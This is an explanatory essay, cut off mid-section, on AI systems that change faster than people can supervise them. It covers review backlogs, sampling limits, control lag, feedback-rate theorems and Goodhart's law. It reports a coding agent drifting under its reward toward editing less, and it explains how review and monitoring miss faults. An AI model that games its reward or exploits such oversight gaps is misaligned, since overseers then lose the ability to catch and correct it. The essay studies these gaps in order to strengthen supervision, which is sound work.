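# When a system improves faster than people can supervise it

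## What it means for a system to improve faster than people can supervise it

A system improves faster than people can supervise it when changes that raise its performance come too quickly for anyone to notice problems, fix them, or switch the system off in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the most impressive learning machine of the day played checkers. It has become pressing because some companies now update their AI products several times a day, and because AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

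### Systems, scores and supervisors

A "system" here is any machine, program or AI model that does a job. A modified system is one that people have changed, or that has changed itself, to do the job better. Whoever makes the change needs a score to tell whether it helped. This score, called the performance measure or proxy, stands in for the intended goal, which is the result people want, but captures it only in part.

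An online shop might hand its refund requests to a software agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. The shop wants customers to get the money they are owed and no more. Nobody can measure that directly, so the shop scores the agent on the share of requests it closes within a day without a clerk's help. This measure is reasonable, but an agent could get a perfect score by immediately refusing every request.

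People respond to that possibility by supervising the system. A clerk who reads a sample of yesterday's decisions is monitoring the agent. An engineer who rewrites its instructions after the clerk finds a fault is correcting it, and a manager who switches it off is stopping it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" in a similar way, to cover both control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which often detects and repairs them afterwards. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if some means of control exists, so the clerk's reading saves no money if nobody can change the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk.

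Supervision requires more than an off switch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should). If only the shop's manager may switch the agent off, and the manager is on a long flight, the shop has technical control but no institutional control. The paper's definition also limits control to the period "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

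### How fast a system acts and how fast it changes

The time limit matters in different ways depending on whether the system acts quickly or changes quickly. Speed of action is how much a system does in a given period. The refund agent, for example, might settle 5,000 requests a day. Speed of change is how often a new version replaces the old one.

Suppose the shop needs two days to check a new version of the agent properly, by replaying old requests, reading a sample of fresh decisions and going through complaints. With monthly updates, the staff finish the check and then have about four weeks with an agent they know. With daily updates, two newer versions have gone live by the time they finish. Now suppose the agent updates itself every hour, using the results of its own decisions to adjust its internal settings and then putting the new version to work. This is self-modification. By the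 end of the two-day check, the agent has gone through 48 updates that no person decided on, and the staff's report describes a version that is no longer in use.

Throughout all this the agent has settled 5,000 requests a day, so its speed of action has not changed. If the shop had instead left the agent unchanged for a year and rented it to 49 other shops of the same size, it would be settling 250,000 requests a day. What the staff know about the agent would still be true, but each clerk would see a far smaller share of its work. High speed of action lets a fault do a great deal of damage before anyone steps in, whereas rapid change may leave supervisors watching for faults the agent no longer has.

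Real products combine the two. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, runs a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward, in this case mainly suggestions that users accept. Rolling out a new version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other providers released a model every few months. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same method for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They reported that Cursor could ship an improved version as often as every five hours, after running automated tests for signs that it had got worse. Engineers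 at Cursor still design the reward and watch the results, so this falls short of the hourly refund agent, but it is much closer to that than to the monthly one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the incidents and open questions that build up when developers train or release a new generation of a system before anyone has properly assessed the last. They want laboratories to publish how long each system took to build and how long it took to check. They caution that a review does not have to be faster than training to be adequate, and that no particular ratio between the two times marks the point at which people lose control.

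### Power, opacity and bad goals

Arguments about dangerous machines tend to combine several complaints that are better considered separately. A harbour crane is powerful enough to flatten a lorry, yet its operator understands it, its purpose is plain, it stops when the operator lets go of the lever, and nobody rebuilds it between inspections. Wiener made much the same point about nineteenth-century machines, which he considered far less hazardous than those of 1960 because they involved power without any degree of thinking or communication.

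A system can also be opaque without outpacing the people who supervise it. Suppose nobody can explain how the refund agent reaches its verdicts, but it only makes recommendations, and a clerk has a week to accept or overrule each one. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that not understanding a system may reflect the limits of science, whereas building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice.

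Composer is a real example of a system with a bad goal that people could still supervise. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made and carried no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, and it began to edit less often. Although updates were frequent, the team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

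Speed can be harmless. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for any human to oversee in real time. Engineers understand it well enough to build in limits beforehand, so the supervision takes place before the engine starts. The refund agent that updates itself every hour is harder to supervise because its other properties add to the problem of speed. Opacity makes each check slower, a poor performance measure leaves more faults to find, and the agent's power determines how much harm a missed fault can do.

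### Wiener's argument and the stopping car

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in a 1960 paper against the belief that machines produce only what people put into them, so their owners can always step in and change course. His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program chooses moves using fixed weights on factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The IBM program periodically reviewed the record of past games to work out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

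Wiener thought a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, though he granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build. Human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He therefore thought that understanding should develop in step with performance.

He also saw that the power to intervene is not enough. People with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nerves, may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because they cannot sense what position they are in. The operator of a fast machine can likewise have a working switch and not know that it is time to use it.

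Wiener's best-known illustration is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy left alone in the house enchants a broom to carry water, cannot make it stop, and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Wiener asked what would have happened if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. He might have drowned before finding it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Such a factory need not run very fast to ruin its owner, as long as the damage is done before he learns of the problem. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time and cannot undo what it has done, they had better be quite sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

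Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reprints, Samuel insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's. Even if Samuel was right, Wiener's point about timing holds, because it requires only a machine that carries out its instructions faster than its owner can revise them. The broom, for example, flooded the house by doing what the boy had told it to do.

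Wiener compared the predicament to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react and stop it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* describes this in terms of stopping distance, which is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking begins, and even perfect brakes would not shorten that distance. The same holds for the refund agent. Suppose an update at noon makes it pay 100 false claims an hour. If a clerk notices at three and the manager decides at four to shut the agent off, it has already paid 400 false claims. Response time runs from the start of a fault to the end of its effects, so it includes all four of those hours.

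The car illustrates speed of action better than speed of change. It would illustrate both if somebody swapped the car every hour for one with a different weight and different brakes. The driver's sense of when to start braking, learned on earlier cars, would then be of little use.

### The argument for concern in six premises

AI Impacts, a research group, makes a broad argument. It includes the speed at which AI might bring new weapons or transform society, and it concludes with a future that is bad by human standards. A narrower argument, about whether people can supervise a given system, has six premises.

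1. Actions and changes arrive faster than people can review them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a safety argument from Google DeepMind, warns that the output of AI systems may exceed what people can realistically review. At the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human code review has already become a bottleneck; as of May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company adopted.

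2. Scores do not reveal the faults that matter. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Tests also cover only what their designers thought of, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

3. The pace of improvement will last or rise. One reason it might is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The statement by laboratory employees, whose text thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, speaks of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding or control.

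4. Assisted supervision will not keep up. People can use AI to read logs and review changes, and the premise is that even with this help they fall behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved monitoring, or alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend), well enough to go on scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

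5. Harm comes before correction or stopping. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not be effective against an agent whose actions are irreversible.

6. Nobody will hold the system within limits that restore supervision. The shop could go back to monthly updates, but it may fear a rival that does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same bind among AI companies, each of which can slow its own pace and none of which can slow the others. In November 2026 ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) relayed one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, even though its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

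If all six premises hold, some system will eventually do serious harm that its supervisors would have prevented at a slower pace. The argument needs every premise. If scores did expose the important faults, for instance, it would matter much less that people cannot read everything. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all six hold at about 26%. The actual figure should be higher because the premises are linked. When a system changes every hour, the first, fourth and fifth all become more likely. A premise can also hold for one system and not for another. The refund agent that updates itself every hour may well satisfy the first premise but not the fifth, if the shop can get its money back.

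## The gap between what a system does and what people can review

The first premise, that actions and changes arrive faster than people can review them, is easier to test by measuring the monitoring gap. This is the number of actions and changes that need review in a given period, minus the number that supervisors can review well in that period. If the gap is negative, supervisors have time to spare. If it is positive, some of the work will have to wait, go live unread, or be reviewed too quickly.

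### How a review queue grows

Suppose the online shop's engineers and the refund agent itself together make 40 changes a day to the agent's instructions, and the staff can properly review 25. The monitoring gap is 15 changes a day, so after 20 days the backlog is 300 changes. A change made then will wait 12 days while the staff review the 300 ahead of it. Each further day adds about 14 hours to the wait.

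*AI Space Physics* (2026), a proposal for governing institutions in which AI agents act, writes the backlog as B(t+1) = max(0, B(t) + A(t) − R). Here B is the number of items waiting, A the number that arrive in one step, and R the number that reviewers can handle in one step. The "max" keeps the backlog from falling below zero. If the shop made 15 changes on some days and 35 on others, averaging 25, the backlog would still grow slowly over time, because reviewers who run out of work on a quiet day cannot review later changes in advance. Capacity therefore has to exceed average arrivals by some margin.

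Counting changes can also understate reviewers' workload, so hours of review are a better measure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, while the length of a typical change roughly doubled. If reading time grows in proportion to length, each developer now produces about three times as much work for reviewers, rather than 51% more.

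A lower average time per task does not guarantee a shorter queue either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI-generated drafts, in which some errors slip through and come back as rework. Suppose one reviewer works an eight-hour day and 20 tasks arrive at random times. If every task takes 20 minutes by hand, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes before the reviewer starts a task. Suppose AI drafts then cut 19 tasks in 20 to ten minutes each, but the twentieth contains an error and eventually takes two and a half hours. The average time per task falls to 17 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 87 minutes. This happens because the formula depends on the squares of the task times, so one very long task can add more to the wait than many short ones.

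A backlog's effect on safety depends on whether changes take effect before or after review. If the shop holds back every change until someone approves it, the agent runs only on instructions that a person has read. This delays every change, including repairs, which wait in the same queue unless somebody moves them to the front. If changes take effect at once, the agent on day 20 is running with 300 changes that nobody has read. A faulty change made that day will operate for 12 days before a reviewer opens it, and by then 480 newer changes will have gone in, some of which may depend on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that, for single actions, a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person arrives after the action that matters.

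The shop might instead tell its staff to read all 40 changes each day. The backlog disappears from the records, but each change now gets five-eighths of the review time it needs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, guards against this by setting a fixed cap on review hours in any period. The cap keeps reviews substantive but doesn't limit the backlog. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear changes.

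*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which can show a manager whether they are rushing. Suppose the shop's staff catch 90% of planted errors when they review 25 changes a day but only 50% when they review 40. They would then catch half of the faults by reading all 40 changes, and 56% by reading 25 and skipping the other 15.

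### What a clean sample proves

Nobody at the shop will read all 5,000 refund decisions a day. A clerk reads a sample, and the shop has to judge how much it can infer about the rest from a sample with no errors.

Suppose the clerk picks 50 decisions at random and finds no fault. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of 50 clean decisions in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The clerk can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below roughly 6%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when n checks find no fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment does not cause that side effect.

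At 5,000 decisions a day, a 6% error rate means 300 wrong ones. The 6% limit depends on how many decisions the clerk checks and hardly at all on how many the agent makes. If the shop rents the agent out and it settles 250,000 requests a day, 50 checks with no errors still give a limit of 6%, which now allows up to 15,000 wrong decisions a day.

Samples like this are good for finding common faults. If the agent got one decision in ten wrong, a sample of 50 would miss the problem only about one time in 200. But if the agent pays a very large sum to a fraudster once a day, the day's sample has a 1% chance of including that payment, and a clerk who checks 50 decisions every day would need 100 days on average to find one. To show with 95% confidence that such payments are rarer than one in 5,000 decisions, the clerk would need 15,000 clean checks, which is as many decisions as the agent makes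 in three days.

*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, shows how much difference this arithmetic can make. It looked for RNA fragments that occur in tumours but not in healthy tissue. Once the researchers asked whether they had examined enough healthy samples to support a claim of absence, the number of candidates that passed fell from 981 to 8 by one criterion and to 25 by another. The paper notes that when a fragment is rare, finding none is the expected result whether or not healthy tissue contains it.

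The 6% limit depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a modified system. One is that the clerk recognises every fault in the sample. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. A clerk who reads 1% of decisions, spots 80% of the faults in them and gets 90% of those fixed has dealt with about 0.7% of all faults.

The other assumption is that the agent stays the same while the clerk checks it. If it updates itself every hour, 50 checks spread over a day are about two per version. Two clean checks rule out only fault rates above 78%. Checks on earlier versions still help if the versions are similar, but the clerk is checking partly to find out whether they are.

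Researchers can sometimes use a small sample to estimate risks that a count of failures would miss. Tests of language models typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models answer billions a day once released. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even when the model had not given one. They drew a line through the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

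This method improves on the rule of three, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send, and its forecasts can change depending on which queries are in the test. Each forecast also applies to only one fixed model, so a developer who ships a new version every few hours would need a new forecast each time, or some reason to think the old one still held.

### Why flagged cases mislead

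Supervisors often spend their time on flagged cases, such as those that draw a complaint, set off an alarm or involve an unusually large payment. This is a sensible way to find faults, but flagged cases are not a random sample, so they give a poor estimate of how many faults there are.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 100 customers in a day and wrongly pays another 100. Sixty of the refused customers complain, but none of the wrongly paid ones do. The clerk who reads the complaints finds 60 errors, all of them wrongful refusals, and asks the engineers to make the agent more generous. Complaints then fall even though wrongful payments rise. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing as a case in which feedback masked errors in this way. Software sends patrols to districts with many recorded crimes, the patrols record more crimes there, and the software's predictions look better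 than they are.

If the clerk reads 50 flagged decisions and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate for flagged decisions only. The shop also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged ones, even though this will seem like a waste of time on most days.

### When the next change comes before the response

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines control lag, which concerns the timing of changes rather than the quantity of work. It occurs when the interval between consequential changes to a deployed system is shorter than the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If the shop's staff need two days to do this, daily updates to the refund agent cause control lag but monthly updates do not.

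Lag and the monitoring gap can each occur without the other. Suppose a new version arrives each day and each takes one reviewer two days to check. Three reviewers can keep up indefinitely, so there is no monitoring gap and no backlog. There is still a lag, because every report describes a version that newer ones have replaced. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten the lag much, because two people often cannot check one version in half the time. The agent with monthly updates causes no lag, but it makes far more decisions than the clerks can read.

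Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the condition proves little. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. If the shop's payment software refuses any refund above the original purchase price, rewording the agent's instructions can't get around that limit, however often it happens. The size of the changes matters too. Manheim and Homewood instead compare the time people need to understand and react with the time it takes for harm to occur. By that standard, a two-day lag might be tolerable for a change that could do no serious damage within a month.

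Control lag is appealing because it compares two lengths of time that a company could record. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a broader "capability–control gap", the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, but they concede that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two.

### What people can afford to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) analyze the problem in terms of cost. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Of all the tasks in an economy, m_A is the share that an AI agent can do for less than a human's wage, and m_H is the share whose results a human can check for less than some maximum budget. The measurability gap is the difference, Δm = m_A − m_H.

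In this model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it depends on the feedback delay (how long it takes to find out whether a result is good) and on the experience and pay of the person checking. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to reveal itself. An expert can often tell early how something will turn out, but expertise is expensive. If an expert needs half as long as a novice but charges three times as much per hour, verification costs 50% more.

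Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which agents can cheaply do 70 and humans can cheaply check 50. The gap is 20 percentage points. That figure can understate the problem, because some of the tasks humans can check may not be ones agents can do. If only 40 tasks are in both groups, agents can cheaply do 30 tasks that humans can't cheaply check. The same 30 tasks would go unchecked with a gap of zero if agents could do 50 tasks, humans could check 50, and only 20 were in both groups. For safety, a better measure is the verifiable share, which Catalini and colleagues define separately as the share of tasks that agents can cheaply do and humans can cheaply check.

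Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap is structurally widening. This follows fairly directly from their model's assumptions, in which more computing power lowers the cost of automation but doesn't affect the cost of verification. They recommend investing in tools that would help people verify more, though how much such tools help is an empirical question. Their account adds to the queue example a reason why a monitoring gap might persist. The shop could hire enough staff to review all 40 changes a day, but may decide that the reviews would cost more than they are worth.

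### How much feedback an unstable process needs

The most exact of these results comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In an unstable system, a small error grows if nobody corrects it. The data-rate theorem gives the smallest rate of feedback above which a controller can stabilise such a system (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009, *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*). In the simplest case, the error grows by a factor of *a* at each step, and the controller needs more than log₂(*a*) bits of feedback per step, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

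For example, any deviation from the target temperature in a tank of liquid might triple every minute, so that a = 3 and log₂(a) is about 1.58. Random disturbances shift the temperature by up to a quarter of a degree in either direction. Each minute a gauge sends one signal to a controller, which heats or cools the tank. At the start, the controller's only information is that the temperature is within one degree of the target, a range two degrees wide.

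If the gauge can send four different signals (two bits), it can report which quarter of the range the temperature is in, which narrows the range to 0.5 degrees. Over the next minute that triples to 1.5 degrees, the disturbances add another 0.5, and the range is again 2 degrees wide. The controller can centre that range on the target and repeat this indefinitely. If the gauge can send only two signals (one bit), it narrows the range to 1 degree, but the range widens to 3.5 degrees after a minute, 5.75 after two and more than 9 after three. With three signals (log₂(3) bits), the range still widens by 0.5 degrees a minute because of the disturbances.

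No controller, however skilled, can get around this limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that when the number of available signals is the same at every step, the smallest number that works is the whole-number part of a, plus one. The tank therefore needs four signals, and a single bit per step is enough whenever a is at least 1 and below 2. The paper's scheme works even if very large disturbances occasionally occur. Most of the time, the bit shows which side of the target the system is on. Every so often, it shows instead whether the system is still inside the expected range. If not, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system.

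If the temperature error tripled every ten seconds instead of every minute, the controller would need six times as many bits per minute. The same reasoning might apply to AI, with the system's departure from what people want as the error and human reviews as the feedback. A system that changes ten times as fast would then need ten times as much review, and even perfect reviewers would fail if they did less than some minimum amount.

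The analogy is a useful warning that such a minimum can exist, but it has several limits. The theorem applies to errors that compound. An agent that wrongly refuses 2% of requests today and 2% tomorrow has a growth factor of 1, so the minimum is log₂(1), which is zero. Its wrong decisions accumulate until somebody intervenes, but its error rate stays constant. An agent that retrains on its own decisions might well have compounding errors, but nobody knows the value of a for it, or whether one fixed number would describe their growth.

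Counting bits also doesn't measure how well people can review a system, since a clerk's ten-page report contains many thousands of bits and may contain none about the fault that matters. The tank's gauge measures the quantity being controlled, whereas supervisors of an AI system often have only a performance measure that captures part of what they care about. The theorem also assumes that each correction immediately has its intended effect.

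Control theorists have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) deals with systems whose parameters are not exactly known, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) deals with a system that grows unpredictably. The second paper finds that a finite number of bits can be enough to control a system despite this unpredictable growth. Both papers still assume a known kind of equation, which may stop describing a system that rewrites itself.

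*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies similar mathematics more directly to AI. It treats the person giving feedback as a channel of limited capacity, through which information about what people want must pass to reach the model. The paper covers training a model on human judgements, and does not give a way to work out how many reviewers a running system needs.

### Enough responses for what can go wrong

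Supervisors need enough different responses as well as enough feedback. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, expressed this in his law of requisite variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states it as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R). Variety, V, is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. E is the system being regulated, R is the regulator, and E′ is what remains after regulation. If the refund agent can go wrong in eight ways that call for different remedies (three bits), and the manager can only leave it on or switch it off (one bit), at least two bits of variety remain, which means at least four different outcomes.

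*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that variety has a time dimension. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater. The paper also distinguishes what a regulator could do from what it will do in practice. A manager who has the authority to switch off the agent, but would never do so in the week before Christmas, has less variety than that formal authority implies.

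Some writers draw stronger conclusions from Ashby's law than it supports. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for overseeing AI agents in companies, maintains that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically, not managerially", since agents' possible behaviour multiplies with their number and tools while human capacity stays fixed. But nobody has counted the variety of either the agents or their supervisors, and much of what agents can do makes no difference to anyone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law more modestly, to argue that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of tool for agents that keep producing new behaviour. It describes this as an application of Ashby's idea, "not an information-theoretic proof". Supervisors can also reduce the variety they have to match by restricting what the agents are able to do.

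### Most changes need no human review

Ordinary software has long done more than anyone could read, mostly without disaster. The monitoring gap includes only what needs review. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting does not need as much attention as adding a rule about who gets paid. *When Agents Act Unwatched* accepts that a step which only reads data may need no interruption, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and send novel, irreversible or high-impact ones to people.

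The objection is a strong one. If only 12 of the shop's 40 daily changes need a person to review them, 25 reviews a day are more than enough. Reviewers fall behind only when more than 62.5% of the changes need review. Read literally, the first premise is true of almost every automated system and not very alarming. To support the wider argument, it has to mean that more changes and actions need review than people can handle, or that nobody can tell which ones need it.

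The second possibility is more troubling, because somebody or something has to sort the changes first. The work involved is seldom the obstacle. If sorting a change takes a tenth as long as reviewing it, sorting all 40 takes as long as four reviews and leaves time for 21. Errors in sorting are harder to deal with. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. A small fraction of these can cause severe incidents through subtle interactions or faulty settings, and such a change may look routine to whoever sorts it.

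Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, reviewers who read the 1,000 flagged changes would see 30 of them, compared with about 5 if they read 1,000 at random. The other 20 would go through among the 9,000 changes that nobody read.

Meta combines this score with fixed rules and an AI reviewer to let some low-risk changes take effect without human review. Changes that went through this process caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that difference may arise because the process selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned to it at random.

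Some automated sources of changes must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, over a minimum number of changes, before they can skip human review. The requirement is reasonable, but the rule of three applies here too, so a source that has made 300 changes without an incident could still cause an incident once in every 100 changes.

Checking the sorter runs into the same sampling problem. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed changes, reviewers would have to read about 1,250 of the 9,000 unflagged ones, which is more than the whole flagged pile. Meta can estimate how well its score works with less effort because incidents are usually easy to notice. A service fails, and engineers trace the failure to a particular change. The sorter can't learn from a fault that stops no service and lowers no score.

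## Why rising scores can hide failures

The second premise is that some faults do not lower any score. This happens partly because no test covers everything. A worse problem is that working to raise a score can make it less trustworthy, so that the same changes that raise the score make the intended result worse.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, which often occur together.

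Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind, and nobody can avoid it. An imperfect measure is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the online shop tests many versions of its refund agent for a day each and keeps the top scorer, that version probably had easy requests that day as well as good instructions.

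In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among ordinary versions of the refund agent, those that close more requests within a day may well please more customers, but the version that closes every request does so by refusing them all.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but building enough of them in one place will change the wind. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique may raise their marks without teaching them more of the subject.

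Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people exploit a measure for their own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, fraudsters who discover which wording the refund agent pays fastest will all use it, and the agent's score will go up.

### Picking the best of 1,000

The regressional form is easy to calculate. Suppose the shop has 1,000 candidate versions of the agent, and each version's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

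The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. Each score is the sum of two such values, quality and error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score. The shop therefore believes its agent's quality is about 4.6 when it is about 2.3.

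More generally, the share of a high score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this for normal distributions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If the standard deviation of the error were 2 instead of 1, the winner's score would rise to about 7.2, but its true quality would fall to 1.4.

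Still, 2.3 is much better than the average of 0 that the shop would get by choosing at random, and choosing from a million candidates would raise it to 3.4. When only this form of Goodhart's law applies, the score overstates progress, but more selection always helps.

### When huge errors are common enough

That reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. One candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The refund agent might have such errors if a few versions happened to trigger a bug that counted each refusal as hundreds of closed requests.

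| Candidates | Winner's score, bell-curve error | Winner's true quality | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

When error is heavy-tailed, selecting for higher scores improves true quality at first, but the gain disappears as selection becomes extreme. A true quality of even 6 is so rare that a score of 56 almost always belongs to an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the average quality of the candidates that reach it approaches the average of all candidates.

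The opposite theorem shows that true quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, provided that quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail. Without independence, this can fail even when the error has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exactly right about very good and very bad candidates, and makes bell-curve errors only about mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very highest scores go to mediocre candidates it overrated.

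When a score's errors are larger where true quality is lower, selecting for higher scores can reduce quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which stricter selection drives true quality down to its minimum. In this example, quality falls faster when large errors are rarer. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling the required score cuts average quality to a quarter; if it falls as 1/x⁴, to a sixteenth. So a developer who has checked only how often huge errors occur doesn't know whether stricter selection is safe.

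### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is therefore a performance measure used in place of human judgement.

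To find where a reward model's score diverges from the true quality of answers, the team needed quality judgements for a vast number of answers, and human judgements would have cost too much. They therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

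The experiments optimized for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step.

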